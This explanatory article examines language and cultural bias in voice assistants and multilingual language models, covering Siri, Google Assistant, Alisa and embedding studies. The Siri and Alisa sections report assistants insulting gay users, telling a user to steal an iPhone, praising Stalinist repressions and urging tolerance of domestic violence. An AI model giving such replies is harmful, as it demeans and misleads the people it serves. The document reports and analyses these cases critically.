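# Language and cultural bias in voice assistants and large language models

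## What the question is, and how an assistant can come to answer differently

In September 2017, a screenshot spread across the Russian-speaking internet showing how two voice assistants responded to "I feel sad". Google Assistant replied in English, "I wish I had arms so I could give you a hug". Alisa, the assistant of the Russian search company Yandex, replied in Russian, "No one said life was about having fun", in the translation that Longreads reprints.

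Research on language and cultural bias in AI assistants studies cases like this one in both voice assistants and large language models. A voice assistant takes a spoken request and replies aloud or carries out a task, such as playing a song. A large language model learns from very large amounts of text how to continue text, and its developer then trains it further to answer requests; ChatGPT and Gemini are built on such models. Researchers ask whether people get equally good answers in every language, whether the answers express different attitudes, and whose attitudes those are. They usually explain what they find by the dominance of English in the text from which the models learn. That may well explain a good deal about language models, but it cannot explain Google's reply in the 2017 screenshot, because a person wrote it.

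### How a scripted assistant picks a reply

Google's *Ask a Techspert* describes the stages in which Google Assistant works. The device listens for the phrase "Hey Google". A neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, set by training on examples) turns the speech that follows into text. Another network identifies the type of request, such as a search or a command to turn on the lights. The system then ranks the possible answers by how certain its interpretation is and how relevant each answer would be, based partly on how satisfied earlier users were with similar responses. The device speaks or displays the top answer.

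The Assistant answers a question about dog parks from Google Maps, but it answers small talk with lines that writers prepared in advance. When Time visited those writers in 2017, novelists, comedians and a former Pixar employee were debating how the Assistant should reply to people in various moods. They had it answer "I'm stressed out" with "You must have a ton on your mind. How can I help?" According to Newsday, three women in Manhattan worked on the jokes and pick-me-ups among its tens of thousands of responses. The hug was one of these prepared lines, and more than one statement could trigger it. Hmm Daily's *The Worst Thing We Read Yesterday* (2018) quotes the writer Judith Shulevitz, who received it after telling the Assistant "I'm lonely".

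Scripted answers fail abruptly when a user says something the script doesn't cover. The Assistant had a carefully written answer to "I'm lonely", but Time found that it responded to "I feel like no one likes me" by saying that it did not understand.

Alisa, which Yandex designed for Russian users, mixed replies written by people with replies from a trained network. Yandex added the network, a neural "chit-chat" engine for open-ended conversation, around the time of Alisa's public launch. Language models have since been replacing the older assistants. Yandex (2024) announced that a language model now ran all of Alisa, and that the share of queries it could handle had risen from 60% to 95%. Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, reported that Google began removing its Assistant from phones in favour of Gemini in September 2026. Smart speakers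 and displays will follow on August 2, 2027, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*.

### How a language model produces one

A language model generates its replies rather than choosing them from a list. Its developer makes it in two stages. In the first and largest, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text. The training software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that the actual next token would have been more probable. Training reduces the sum, over all the text, of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A token adds about 0.7 to the sum if the model gave it a probability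 of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns to produce plausible text in any language that appears often enough in the training text.

Given "I feel sad", a model fresh from pretraining might produce the next line of a diary or song rather than a helpful answer. Fine-tuning is the later training that shapes how the model answers. Developers train the model on chosen examples of good conversations and on the judgments of people who compare two answers to the same request, which makes answers of the preferred kind more probable. Whether a sad user gets sympathy, a question or a helpline number depends heavily on this stage.

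When someone types a request, the model calculates probabilities for the first token of the reply, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The model uses the same internal numbers for every language, but Russian words in the request make different continuations probable than English words do, which is enough to make the answers differ. Two replies may also differ by chance alone, so one screenshot in each language proves little, and a careful test has to repeat the question many times.

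Attitudes can enter at either stage. Some views may appear far more often than others in the pretraining text, which is mostly English for the best-known models. The raters, or the company's instructions to them, may also favour some views. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a study of ten language models, reviews earlier findings that such models lean towards the values of English-speaking countries, especially the United States. It leaves open whether the cause is the training text or fine-tuning by American companies.

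### Four causes of a different answer

When the same request gets different answers in two languages, there are at least four possible causes, and people regularly mistake one for another.

The simplest explanation is that the user has addressed two different products. A woman in Lisbon asks one company's assistant, in English, whether to lend her brother money, and it suggests some questions to ask him first. She asks another company's assistant in Portuguese, and it advises against the loan. The second assistant might have advised against it in English too, but she can't know because she changed both the company and the language. The 2017 comparison has the same weakness.

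One assistant may also have different scripts in different languages. For example, its English-language writers might answer "I'm bored" with a joke, while its writers in Tokyo, working separately, suggest a walk. If the Finnish team has not yet written a reply to that phrase, the assistant tells Finnish users that it did not understand. Any bias here would come from a few identifiable writers, and an editor could quickly remove it.

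An assistant may also answer differently because it is less skilled in one language, most likely a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text to train on. Suppose a tenant asks a model in English whether she may hold back rent over a broken boiler, and it sets out the usual rules. Asked in Amharic, it misreads the word for boiler and gives advice about kettles. The second answer reflects a language error, not an Ethiopian view of landlords. Researchers can detect such errors because they also appear in tasks where culture plays no part, such as arithmetic. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites earlier work on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in which requests in languages other than English could lower performance even on tasks that do not depend on language. Poor skill can still be mistaken for an attitude, since a model that can produce only short stock phrases in a language may seem cold in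 it.

The last possibility is that the model expresses different values with equal skill. Suppose a nurse asks in English, and again in Korean, whether to take a job abroad when her parents want her nearby. Both answers are fluent and accurate, including on the visa rules, but the English one presents the decision as hers alone, while the Korean one includes advice to settle it with her parents before she applies. This is what most people mean by cultural bias. It is by far the hardest of the four possibilities to establish, because a researcher must first rule out the other three by using one model, making sure no script is involved, and checking that the model is competent in both languages.

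The two requests must also mean the same thing, and translation can change the meaning even when the tester is careful. *LLMs and Cultural Values* used the official translations of an international survey, one item of which asks about "having casual sex". The German version refers to frequently changing partners and fleeting relationships, while the Arabic version refers to sex outside a formal, marital relationship. A model could answer these differently even if its opinion were the same in both languages.

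### Answers that differ, and answers that are too alike

The complaint so far has been about difference by language, which means that the same request gets a different answer in another language. The opposite complaint is about uniformity across languages, which means that a model expresses the same norms in every language, whatever the speakers of that language believe. A model can have both faults, as an invented example shows. People in three countries, each with its own language, rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they agree that grown children must look after their ageing parents, and a model answers the same question in each language.

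| | People's average answer | Model's answer in their language |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3 | 3 |
| Country B | 6 | 5 |
| Country C | 9 | 4 |

The model's three answers have both faults, difference by language and uniformity. They change with the language, but they span two points where the people's opinions span six, and all three are close to the opinion of country A. Speakers of C's language receive advice five points away from what their neighbours think.

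Reducing the difference between languages may increase the distance from local opinion, and vice versa. If the developer makes the model answer 3 everywhere, the difference between languages disappears, but the average distance from local opinion rises from 2 points to 3. If the developer makes it answer 3, 6 and 9, the distance falls to 0, but the spread between languages grows from 2 points to 6. *LLMs and Cultural Values* explains that researchers therefore test separately for consistency, which is whether a model gives the same answer across languages, and cultural alignment, which is how closely its answers match the survey answers of people in a given country. The paper doesn't take a position on which is preferable. That probably depends on the request. The answer to a question about the boiling point of water should be the same in every language, but reasonable people disagree about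 whether advice about one's parents should change.

Real models show something like the pattern in the table. The study asked its ten models 63 survey questions in four versions each, for 11 pairs of country and language, and repeated each prompt 12 times, for a total of 332,640 responses. The answers shifted with the language of the prompt, but they stayed closest to the values of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. This was true of Chinese and European models as well as American ones. English is the main language of only one of those four countries, which is some evidence against the idea that the models simply repeat American opinion. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so they are several generations old.

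### Why language is not culture

Both complaints assume that we can say what views the speakers of a language hold, but often we can't. Spanish is the main language of about twenty countries, and an answer that suits people in Madrid may jar with people in Guatemala. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and many Indians will write to a chatbot in English, as will people in Nigeria, Ireland and Singapore. One person may also use several languages. Françoise Beaufays, who leads speech recognition at Google, is a Belgian who speaks Italian at home with her family, may speak French when alone with her children, and speaks English at work. An assistant that inferred her values from language would attribute different values to her depending on which one she was using.

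Studies still pair languages with countries because surveys report their results by country. *LLMs and Cultural Values* matched Arabic with Egypt, Hindi with India and English with the United States, but it describes such matching as "often problematic" and treating a country as a culture as "a gross simplification". National averages also hide disagreement within a country.

Another way to tell a model which country is meant is a country label, a statement in the prompt that the user lives in or comes from a named country. The study did something similar, instructing models to reply from the perspective of, say, a Turkish person. Naming the nationality brought answers closer to that country's survey results than writing in its language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in English. This may be because language is a poor guide to country, or equally because models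 follow explicit instructions more readily than hints.

### The two surveys behind most of the measurements

The World Values Survey has questioned people in almost 120 societies about their values since 1981, using a standard questionnaire and a representative sample of each population. Its subjects include religion, family, work, politics and tolerance of minorities. The seventh round ran from 2017 to 2022, and, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*, an eighth began in January 2024. One question lists qualities that children might learn at home, including obedience, and asks, "Which, if any, do you consider to be especially important?" (IHSN, *Important child qualities*). Respondents may choose up to five. King's College London (2023) reported that 43% of respondents in Britain chose unselfishness, and that the British stood out among 24 countries for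 the importance they gave it. A researcher can give a chatbot the same list and compare its choices with those of respondents in each country.

The Hofstede dimensions are country scores on six traits, which the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede and his colleagues derived from questionnaires, at first from those of IBM employees around the world. Individualism is one trait. Another is power distance, roughly the acceptance of hierarchy. The others are achievement motivation, avoidance of uncertainty, long-term orientation, and indulgence as against restraint. The current version, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), has 24 scored questions, four to each trait. The second asks how important it would be, in an ideal job, to "have a boss (direct superior) you can respect", from 1 for utmost importance to 5 for very little or none. UBC Sauder's *Values Survey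 Module (VSM)* lists it under power distance, for which the formula is

35(*m*07 − *m*02) + 25(*m*20 − *m*23) + *C*

where *m*02 is a group's average answer to question 2, and so on, and *C* is a constant. If one group's average on the boss question is a full point lower than another's, meaning that a respected boss matters more to it, its power distance comes out 35 points higher, other things being equal. The constant behind the published country scores is not public, so a score has no meaning alone. Only the gap between two groups does.

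For that reason, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* page restricts the questionnaire to comparing groups that match in everything except culture. It warns that an individual's scores reflect both the person and the society, and that the two can't be separated. A chatbot is neither an individual nor a matched group, and some of the questions don't suit it. For example, question 15 asks how often the respondent feels nervous or tense, and language models regularly give no direct answer.

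## Voice assistants: Siri, Google Assistant and Alisa

The early evidence about voice assistants is mostly anecdotal. Users recorded odd answers and posted them online, and journalists then asked the company to explain them. The 2017 screenshot is the most famous case. A 2015 video is in one way more informative, because it shows what happened when one company extended an existing assistant to a new language.

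### Russian-language Siri in 2015

Alex, a Russian living in London, posted a video on YouTube on April 11, 2015, according to The Washington Times (2015). In it he questions Apple's voice assistant, Siri, which had recently become available in Russian. Tomchak gives a translation in *Does Russian-language Siri have a problem with gays?*. When Alex asked for gay clubs nearby, Siri replied that it would have turned red if it could. He then asked how to register a gay marriage in the UK. Siri stayed silent the first time and the second time replied, "I will pretend I haven't heard it." Alex told the BBC that he had discovered this by accident while out with friends who had updated their phones, and that the word "lesbian" produced much the same replies.

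Some answers were ruder. Haggis's *Apple criticised over claims Russian version of Siri is homophobic* lists several replies to the question of whether gay marriage is normal, including "You are so rude." Another reply accused the user of uttering obscenities and then eating bread with the same hands, which sounds like scolding a child for swearing at the table.

A team at the BBC's Russian service put similar questions to Siri and got the same responses, so the fault didn't lie in Alex's phone. The answers began to change after the BBC published its article, according to Gizmodo's *Apple Accused of Making the Russian Version of Siri Homophobic*. International Business Times' *Apple Fixes 'Homophobic Siri'* dates the apparent fix to the Tuesday, three days after the video appeared. Apple told the BBC that the replies had been caused by a bug, which had since been fixed. It gave the Guardian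 a single sentence and refused to discuss the cause or how it would prevent a repeat, according to the Irish Times' *Apple refuses to comment over ‘homophobic’ Russian Siri*, which reprints the Guardian's report. The Russian LGBT website lesbiru.com complained that Apple had made the change "quietly, without apologies", as The Moscow Times' *Apple Teaches Russian Siri to Tolerate Gay People* reported.

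After the fix, Siri's answers were polite but not much more useful. When the Guardian tried it in London, Siri answered "I think I might be gay" with a version of Socrates' saying that he knew only that he knew nothing. When asked for the nearest gay bar, it brought up the Wikipedia article on gay bars.

Since Apple never explained the bug, every account of its cause is conjecture. The most popular theory is that someone had entered the Russian word for "gay" as a swear word. Siri gave similar replies to swearing in English, and the remark about obscenities also fits. But when Alex asked whether gay marriage was normal, Siri answered, "I believe this emotion should be considered negative", which would be an odd reply to swearing. The Guardian therefore offered the theory only as a possibility, alongside another, that someone had classed the words as terms for sexual activity rather than orientation.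 The Washington Times presented the swear-word theory as fact, writing that Apple had not explained why Siri "was programed" to treat the word as profanity.

Other people suspected the Russian government. A 2013 law prohibits giving information about homosexuality to anyone under 18, and many English-speaking commenters assumed that Apple had set up Siri to comply. The Guardian thought this made little sense, because people could use Russian-language Siri outside Russia, but Apple may have written one set of Russian replies for users everywhere. A stronger objection is that Apple quickly changed the replies while the law was still in force, so the company evidently did not believe that the law required them.

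If the profanity theory is right, someone put "gay" on a list of rude words and Siri gave its usual response to swearing, so nobody at Apple wrote a hostile answer about gay marriage. The list would still have expressed a social attitude, but only in a single file that one employee could correct in an afternoon. The
 problem would not have depended on the amount of English or Russian training text. Siri's evasive answers on sensitive subjects were not limited to the Russian version. The Guardian recalls that in 2011 Siri declined to give information about abortion clinics.

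### How Google Assistant came to offer a hug

Google's scripted reply about a hug is easier to trace than the other reply in the September 2017 screenshot. Judith Shulevitz gave a fuller version in The Atlantic in November 2018, in a piece that the University of Scranton reprints. When she said she was lonely, the Assistant replied with the line about a hug, then added, "But for now, maybe a joke or some music might help."

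The line follows a rule for writing the Assistant's dialogue from Emma Coats, whom Google had hired from the film studio Pixar. Coats told Shulevitz that the Assistant should talk like a person but never pretend to be one. Saying that it wishes it had arms makes the Assistant sound friendly while admitting that it has none. Its answer about ice cream follows the same rule by recommending Neapolitan without claiming to have tasted it.

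Google was equally deliberate about the voice. James Giangola, a designer of the Assistant's conversation and persona, invented a biography of the character for the actress who recorded it. The character came from Colorado, had a librarian and a physicist for parents, had won a children's quiz show and liked kayaking. Giangola chose Colorado because people there have no distinctive accent, at least to American ears. A small number of people at Google therefore gave the Assistant a culturally specific manner in English on purpose.

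Amazon's writers scripted a different response to a similar statement. When users told Alexa, the assistant in Amazon's speakers, that they felt depressed, it expressed sympathy, told them they were not alone, suggested that they talk to a friend or doctor, and gave the phone number of an American support organisation.

### How Alisa chose what to say

Alisa, which Yandex calls Alice in English, was still in testing when the screenshot spread. Yandex had released a beta version in May 2017 and launched the assistant publicly on October 10. Yandex (2017) called it the first conversational assistant "not restricted to a set of predefined scenarios" and promised a distinct personality with a sense of humour.

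Alisa's personality depended partly on its chit-chat network. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2017 that the network had learned from conversational data from the web, news articles and "even a little Russian literature". Misha Bilenko, Yandex's head of machine intelligence research, called the result "a bit politically incorrect and unsympathetic". He said that people who told Alisa "I am sad" were quite likely to hear "No-one said it was going to be easy".

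*how alice works*, an undated blog post by 54origins, describes how Alisa handles a request. It is a weak source and may describe a later version, but its design was common at the time. The system turns speech into text and classifies the request, much as Google Assistant does. If the request is clear, such as one for the weather, another component picks out the details, and a dialogue manager that uses no machine learning assembles the answer. If it is unclear, the system sends the words either to Yandex's search engine or to the chit-chat network.

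The chit-chat network chooses among candidate replies. It converts the conversation so far into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a piece of text so that similar meanings lie close together. It converts each candidate reply into another embedding and measures how nearly the two lists point in the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

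*u* represents the conversation and *v* the candidate. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. A score of 1 means *u* and *v* point in the same direction. As a simplified example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers. "I feel sad" is (1, 2), a dry remark about life is (2, 3), and a remark about football is (3, −1). The remark about life scores 8 / (2.24 × 3.61), or about 0.99. The remark about football scores 1 / (2.24 × 3.16), or about 0.14, so Alisa makes the remark about life.

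Training adjusts the network so that fitting replies get high scores. The formula doesn't measure whether a reply is kind, true or legal. If Russians online tend to answer a complaint with a joke, a joke will score well. Alisa could pick up habits from its training text this way, much as people now suspect language models do, though Alisa's would be Russian habits. The published accounts don't break down Alisa's training text by language, but a system that picks Russian replies to Russian remarks must have learned almost entirely from Russian.

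Yandex tried to make up for what the scores left out. In Chatbots Magazine's *The Yandex Chatbot* (2017), Bilenko explained that the company filtered responses in advance, blacklisted certain terms and phrases, and let users flag bad answers to help the algorithms avoid similar ones. He also admitted to MIT Technology Review that staff had hand-coded some answers to keep Alisa from being too inappropriate.

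It is therefore uncertain whether the network produced the line in the screenshot. When Yandex's chief technology officer, Mikhail Parakhin, showed the app to Vladimir Putin in September 2017, he said that its answers were not programmed in advance and that the same question could get different ones, according to Global Voices' *Russians Are Receiving Some Uncanny Answers From Alisa*. That would point to the network, but Bilenko's admission shows that this was not true of every answer. Yandex said in its launch announcement that it had added the chit-chat network only "recently", so the network may not have been running when someone took the screenshot. Bilenko also treated the reply to "I am sad" as one that users could expect, and sadness is an obvious subject for a company to check by hand. His version differs slightly in wording from the screenshot's, but that could easily come from translation.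 A person at Yandex probably wrote the line or at least approved it.

### Alisa's first year

Other replies seem much more likely to have come from the network. Users who tried Alisa in October 2017 got a jumble of opinions, many of which Global Voices collected. Alisa said it loved the Moscow football club CSKA, then answered a question about Spartak, another Moscow club, with a chant used by fans of Zenit Saint Petersburg. It told a user who couldn't afford an iPhone to steal one. It said it viewed America "positively" and Russia "neutrally". When someone asked when Putin would leave office, it replied, "Never, obviously."

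The Russian science site N+1 put two phones running Alisa side by side and let them talk to each other. Russian past-tense verbs show the speaker's gender, and Alisa has a woman's name and voice, but the transcript uses both genders. One phone says it is sorry that it has not understood, with the verb in the feminine. A few lines later, the reply "I hadn't forgotten" has its verb in the masculine. A network choosing among remarks that men had typed online could easily make this mistake, while professional writers working on a female character would be unlikely to.

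Some of Alisa's replies were offensive. EWDN's *After praising stalinism, Yandex’s AI assistant takes on Putin* reports that, two weeks after the launch, Facebook user Darya Chermoshanskaya got replies in favour of the Stalinist repressions of the 1930s. The Telegraph reported that Alisa also told users to oppose gay marriage and to put up with domestic violence. Yandex conceded that Alisa had offended users "in a few cases", despite efforts to train it to be supportive and polite. A spokesman said the company reviewed all feedback and made changes to stop flagged content from appearing again.

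Alisa embarrassed Yandex again in August 2018, this time with answers critical of Putin. Users discovered that it would explain why Putin lies. Meduza's *A Russian-speaking virtual assistant briefly rips into Vladimir Putin* (2018) translates part of the answer as "He landed in the Kremlin by accident, and he became president by accident." Asked why Putin was a thief, Alisa mentioned rumours of a fortune of at least $300 billion. By the morning of August 6, it had stopped answering such questions and either brushed them off or offered to search the internet. Yandex did not respond to Meduza's calls, but the change was so sudden that someone at the company almost certainly made it by hand.

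Both Siri in 2015 and Alisa in 2017 gave Russian speakers hostile answers about gay marriage, but probably for different reasons. Siri's answers looked like a few stock lines triggered by the wrong words. Alisa's network could have learned both its hostility and its contempt for the Kremlin from any number of remarks on the web. Yandex could block each bad reply after a user found it, but had no single list of replies to correct.

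### Two emotional cultures, or two companies?

The screenshot owes much of its fame to a 2018 Aeon essay by Polina Aronson and Judith Duportail. They attribute the difference between the two replies to an "elaborate and culturally sensitive process" of teaching machines about human feelings, not to a quirk in the data. They see Google's hug as an expression of emotional capitalism, in which people manage their feelings like an investment and expect happiness in return. Alisa's reply, in their reading, reflects emotional socialism, which treats suffering as unavoidable and values the ability to bear it.

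They do not simply prefer the hug. In a later passage, reprinted in Mad in America's *The Quantified Heart*, they argue that when tools for pursuing happiness are available, the pursuit becomes obligatory. People then blame themselves for failing to feel better instead of questioning the values that set such a high standard. The full version of Google's reply fits this argument because it moves straight from sympathy to a remedy.

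The essay's reading has some merit. Both companies designed a personality for their intended customers and said so. Yandex advertised Alisa as the first AI assistant designed for the Russian market. Its developers consulted sociologists about the name and then surveyed people about the traits they associated with each candidate name. The unsympathetic manner was also popular. Bilenko reported 1.5 million daily users within about two months of the launch, and a spoof social media campaign to elect Alisa president. Even if the network produced the line about having fun by itself, Yandex knew about such replies and was happy to keep them.

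The evidence for two national emotional cultures is much weaker, because the screenshot compares two different products. Other replies from the same period help a little, since they allow a comparison within one language.

| Assistants compared | Subject | Language | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant and Alisa | Sadness | English and Russian | Wishes it could give a hug | Never promised that life was fun |
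| Google Assistant and Alexa | Loneliness; depression | English | Offers a joke or music | Suggests a friend, a doctor or a helpline |
| Siri and Alisa | Who owns Crimea | Russian | Runs a web search | "It's yours" |

Assistants from two American companies gave unhappy English speakers quite different help, although the complaints, loneliness and depression, were not the same. When the television channel Dozhd asked Siri and Alisa in Russian about Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula that Russia annexed in 2014, only Alisa answered. Different companies' assistants evidently talked quite differently even in the same language. A fair test of the essay's claim would need one assistant that worked in both English and Russian, and Alisa spoke only Russian.

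Alisa's other replies also fit the theory badly. Aronson and Duportail themselves list it among the conversational agents that cheer people up, citing its tip to watch cat videos. When a user said "I hate you", it proposed that they both pretend nobody had said it. Recommending cat videos, praising Stalin's repressions and calling Putin an accidental president do not express one coherent outlook, Russian or otherwise. The pair of replies that spread was also likely to be extreme, because users choose what to post and a screenshot of two sympathetic replies would not have been popular.

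Alisa's supposedly Russian character also drew on an American film. Yandex based the assistant's voice on Samantha, the artificial companion in *Her*, and hired Tatyana Shitova, the actress who had dubbed the part into Russian. Google could have given its Assistant a network like Alisa's. MIT Technology Review likens Alisa to an experimental chatbot that Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le built at Google in 2015, which learned from the logs of a computer help desk and gave some very good answers and some bizarre ones. A company with an established brand had more to lose from bizarre answers, which may explain Google's caution just as well as any theory about American attitudes to emotion.

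Anthropologists have found the same problem with national contrasts elsewhere. *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* (White and Katsuno, 2022) compares two traditions of engineering emotional machines. Affective computing, which began in North America and Europe, often relies on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that people everywhere show six basic emotions in their faces. The theory appeals to programmers partly because it comes with a detailed coding system they can put into software. *Kansei* engineering, which developed in Japan in the 1980s, focuses more on how feelings arise between a person, an object and their surroundings.

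White and Katsuno show that this contrast is not a simple one between West and East. Ekman's theory has also influenced well-known Japanese robots, including SoftBank's Pepper and Sony's robot dog AIBO. The word *kansei* began as a translation of the English "sensibility" and the German *Sinnlichkeit*. Some researchers in the field now present it as distinctively Japanese, which makes colleagues uncomfortable because they suspect them of playing up to a foreign stereotype. The article does not discuss voice assistants, but its warning applies to them. Engineers can build a national temperament into a product, but marketers can also claim one to increase sales.

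The 2017 case suggests that Yandex and Google gave their assistants different manners, partly to suit their customers' tastes. English-dominated training data does not explain either reply, because Google's was scripted and Alisa's came either from a Yandex employee or from a network trained on Russian text.

### The move to language models

Yandex began to replace this system in May 2023, when it connected Alisa to YandexGPT, its own large language model. The company said it was the first in the world to put such a model into a virtual assistant. At first, users had to say "Alice, let's get creative!" before asking the model for help with a letter or ideas for a party, and the model did not use its earlier replies in the conversation as context.

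Yandex said at the time that it used books, articles and websites for pretraining, which its search technology had picked out from billions of documents. For fine-tuning, it used hundreds of thousands of well-phrased answers gathered through crowdsourcing and from a team of specialist trainers. By 2024 a language model ran the whole assistant. In October 2025 Yandex gave its models the assistant's name and called the family Alice AI.

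The American companies have adopted language models at different speeds. Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its assistant built on language models, in February 2025. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would help power a new Siri. Google has been removing its Assistant from phones since September 2026, but the Assistant still works on smart speakers and displays, so a few people may still get its reply about a hug.

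The change to language models has made the source of a reply much harder to find. Google could name the people who wrote its Assistant's jokes, and Apple could presumably find the faulty entry in Siri's Russian vocabulary, but a language model's dry answer to a sad user can't be traced to a line in a file. Language models have, however, removed the main obstacle to a fair comparison between languages, since the same model will usually answer in both English and Russian.

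## Emotion and moral judgement in early multilingual models, 2019 to 2023

The first widely used multilingual models learned to predict hidden tokens in a sentence from the rest of it. Google's mBERT learned this way from Wikipedia articles in 102 languages, and XLM-R, which a team at Facebook published in November 2019, learned from 2.5 terabytes of web text in 100 languages. These models could not hold a conversation, but engineers used them to search documents, sort reviews and find answers in a text. By 2022 researchers were also using them to test whether a single system expresses different attitudes in different languages.

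### Why the builders wanted translations to coincide

Before these models, a company that wanted to sort complaints in fifteen languages needed hand-labelled examples in all fifteen, and most labelled examples were in English. A multilingual model can learn a task from English examples and then do it in other languages. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained XLM-R on English examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model then got 89.1% of answers right in English and, with no Swahili examples, 73.9% in Swahili, 15.7 points more than its predecessor. However, training a model of fixed size on 100 languages instead of 7 lowered its average accuracy from 71.8% to 67.7%.

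A model trained on a task in English can do it in Swahili only if it represents a Swahili sentence much as it represents the English equivalent. It represents each sentence as an embedding, as Alisa's chit-chat network did with remarks and replies. In the smaller version of XLM-R, an embedding is a list of 768 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point.

Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, made it an explicit goal that a sentence and its translation should land on the same point. Their method uses two models. The "teacher" already produces good embeddings for English, and the "student", XLM-R, learns to copy it. For each English sentence *s* and its translation *t*, training reduces

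(*M*(*s*) − *M̂*(*s*))² + (*M*(*s*) − *M̂*(*t*))²

where *M* is the teacher's embedding and *M̂* the student's. Both terms measure the distance to the teacher's point for the English sentence. That point never moves, so English is the fixed reference and every other language has to fit it.

They had good practical reasons for this. Training data for sentence embeddings was scarce outside English, and a German search query should find an English document on the same subject. The method also worked. Raw XLM-R's similarity ratings for pairs of sentences in different languages correlated with people's ratings at only 0.18 on average. Training with the best teacher raised the correlation to 0.84.

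Representing a sentence and its translation as the same point helps a search engine, but it may harm a model that has to deal with feelings. "I feel frustrated" has a standard Chinese translation, but a Chinese speaker in the same situation might well choose another phrase. A model that treats the sentence and its translation as identical cannot represent that difference.

### Comparing two maps of emotion

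Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, looked for this loss in 271 emotion words. They machine-translated the English words into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, put each word into two short sentences, such as "I feel joy" and "I am joyful", and averaged the two embeddings. They did this with XLM-R and with four single-language models of the same general design, one for each language.

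The coordinates of "joy" in one model can't be compared directly with those in another, because each model has its own coordinate system. The distances between emotions can be. Havaldar and colleagues illustrate this with the distances from joy to four other emotions (anger, elation, sadness and happiness), which they measured in the English-only model and again in the multilingual one. The similarity score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists:

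*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*b* − *b̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*b* − *b̄*)²)

Here *a* is a distance in the first model, *b* is the matching distance in the second, and *ā* and *b̄* are the averages of the two lists.

| Distance, English-only model | Less the average, 9.42 | Distance, multilingual model | Less the average, 16.96 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.05 | 3.63 | 28.44 | 11.48 | 41.7 |
| 9.85 | 0.43 | 6.68 | −10.28 | −4.4 |
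| 12.55 | 3.13 | 28.48 | 11.52 | 36.0 |
| 2.23 | −7.19 | 4.25 | −12.71 | 91.4 |

The products add up to 164.7. The squared differences add up to 74.9 for the first model and 531.7 for the second, and the square root of 74.9 × 531.7 is 199.5. Dividing 164.7 by 199.5 gives a score of about 0.83. A score of 1 would mean that the emotions' distances from joy follow the same pattern in both models, even if the distances are much larger in one, and a score near 0 would mean that the patterns are unrelated. The score is below 1 mainly because of the emotion in the second row, which is slightly further from joy than average in the English-only model and much closer than average in the multilingual one.

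The actual test used the whole list of words and averaged the scores over all 271 emotions.

| Language | Its own single-language model compared with XLM-R | Compared with English, in single-language models | Compared with English, inside XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.758 | – | – |
| Spanish | 0.318 | 0.222 | 0.628 |
| Chinese | 0.378 | 0.213 | 0.437 |
| Japanese | 0.332 | 0.055 | 0.485 |

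Japanese and English emotion words form almost unrelated patterns in separate models (0.055) but fairly similar ones inside XLM-R (0.485). English kept most of its own pattern in the shared model (0.758), while the other three languages kept far less of theirs. Havaldar and colleagues therefore conclude that XLM-R anchors the other languages to English. The greater similarity between Japanese and English would not show this by itself, since the two patterns might have moved toward each other.

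They then compared XLM-R with a version trained by the teacher-and-student method. English again changed least, with a similarity of 0.483, against 0.332 for Japanese, 0.280 for Spanish and 0.102 for Chinese. The main patterns held when they measured distance and correlation in other ways.

### How far the numbers support the explanation

The rise in similarity is large, but its cause is less certain. Havaldar and colleagues attribute it partly to Wikipedia, whose articles on the same subject in different languages could align the languages during training. Conneau and colleagues, however, trained XLM-R on general web text and used "only monolingual data", with no sentences paired with their translations. English supplied only slightly more of that text than Russian (300.8 gibibytes against 278.0), and the training software oversampled languages with less text. A shared vocabulary and a single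 set of parameters might be enough to make languages more similar within the model.

The choice of models may also explain some of English's stability. The English-only model (RoBERTa) and XLM-R came from overlapping teams that used similar methods, while other groups built the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese models from different kinds of text. Two closely related models would probably agree better than two unrelated ones in any language. The study also doesn't compare any pair of languages without English, such as Spanish and Japanese. If those pairs moved together just as much, the languages may have converged on a common pattern that isn't particularly English.

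Machine translation reduced the 271 English emotion words to 247 different words in Spanish, 246 in Japanese and 210 in Chinese. Where two English words share one Chinese translation, the distance between them drops to zero, which distorts the Chinese map. This can't easily explain the main result, though, because the single-language models and XLM-R were given the same translated words.

### Pride and shame

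Havaldar and colleagues also tested for a cultural difference that psychologists have documented, because Japanese embeddings can differ from English ones without accurately reflecting Japanese culture. Americans tend to express pride openly, while people in Japan tend to restrain it and are more accepting of shame. The researchers drew two axes through the embeddings, one from unpleasant to pleasant and one from calm to intense, and marked where "I am proud" and "I am ashamed" fell in each language. As they had predicted, pride was slightly more pleasant in English than in Japanese, and shame was slightly less pleasant. But pride was not more intense in English, and they called the result inconclusive.

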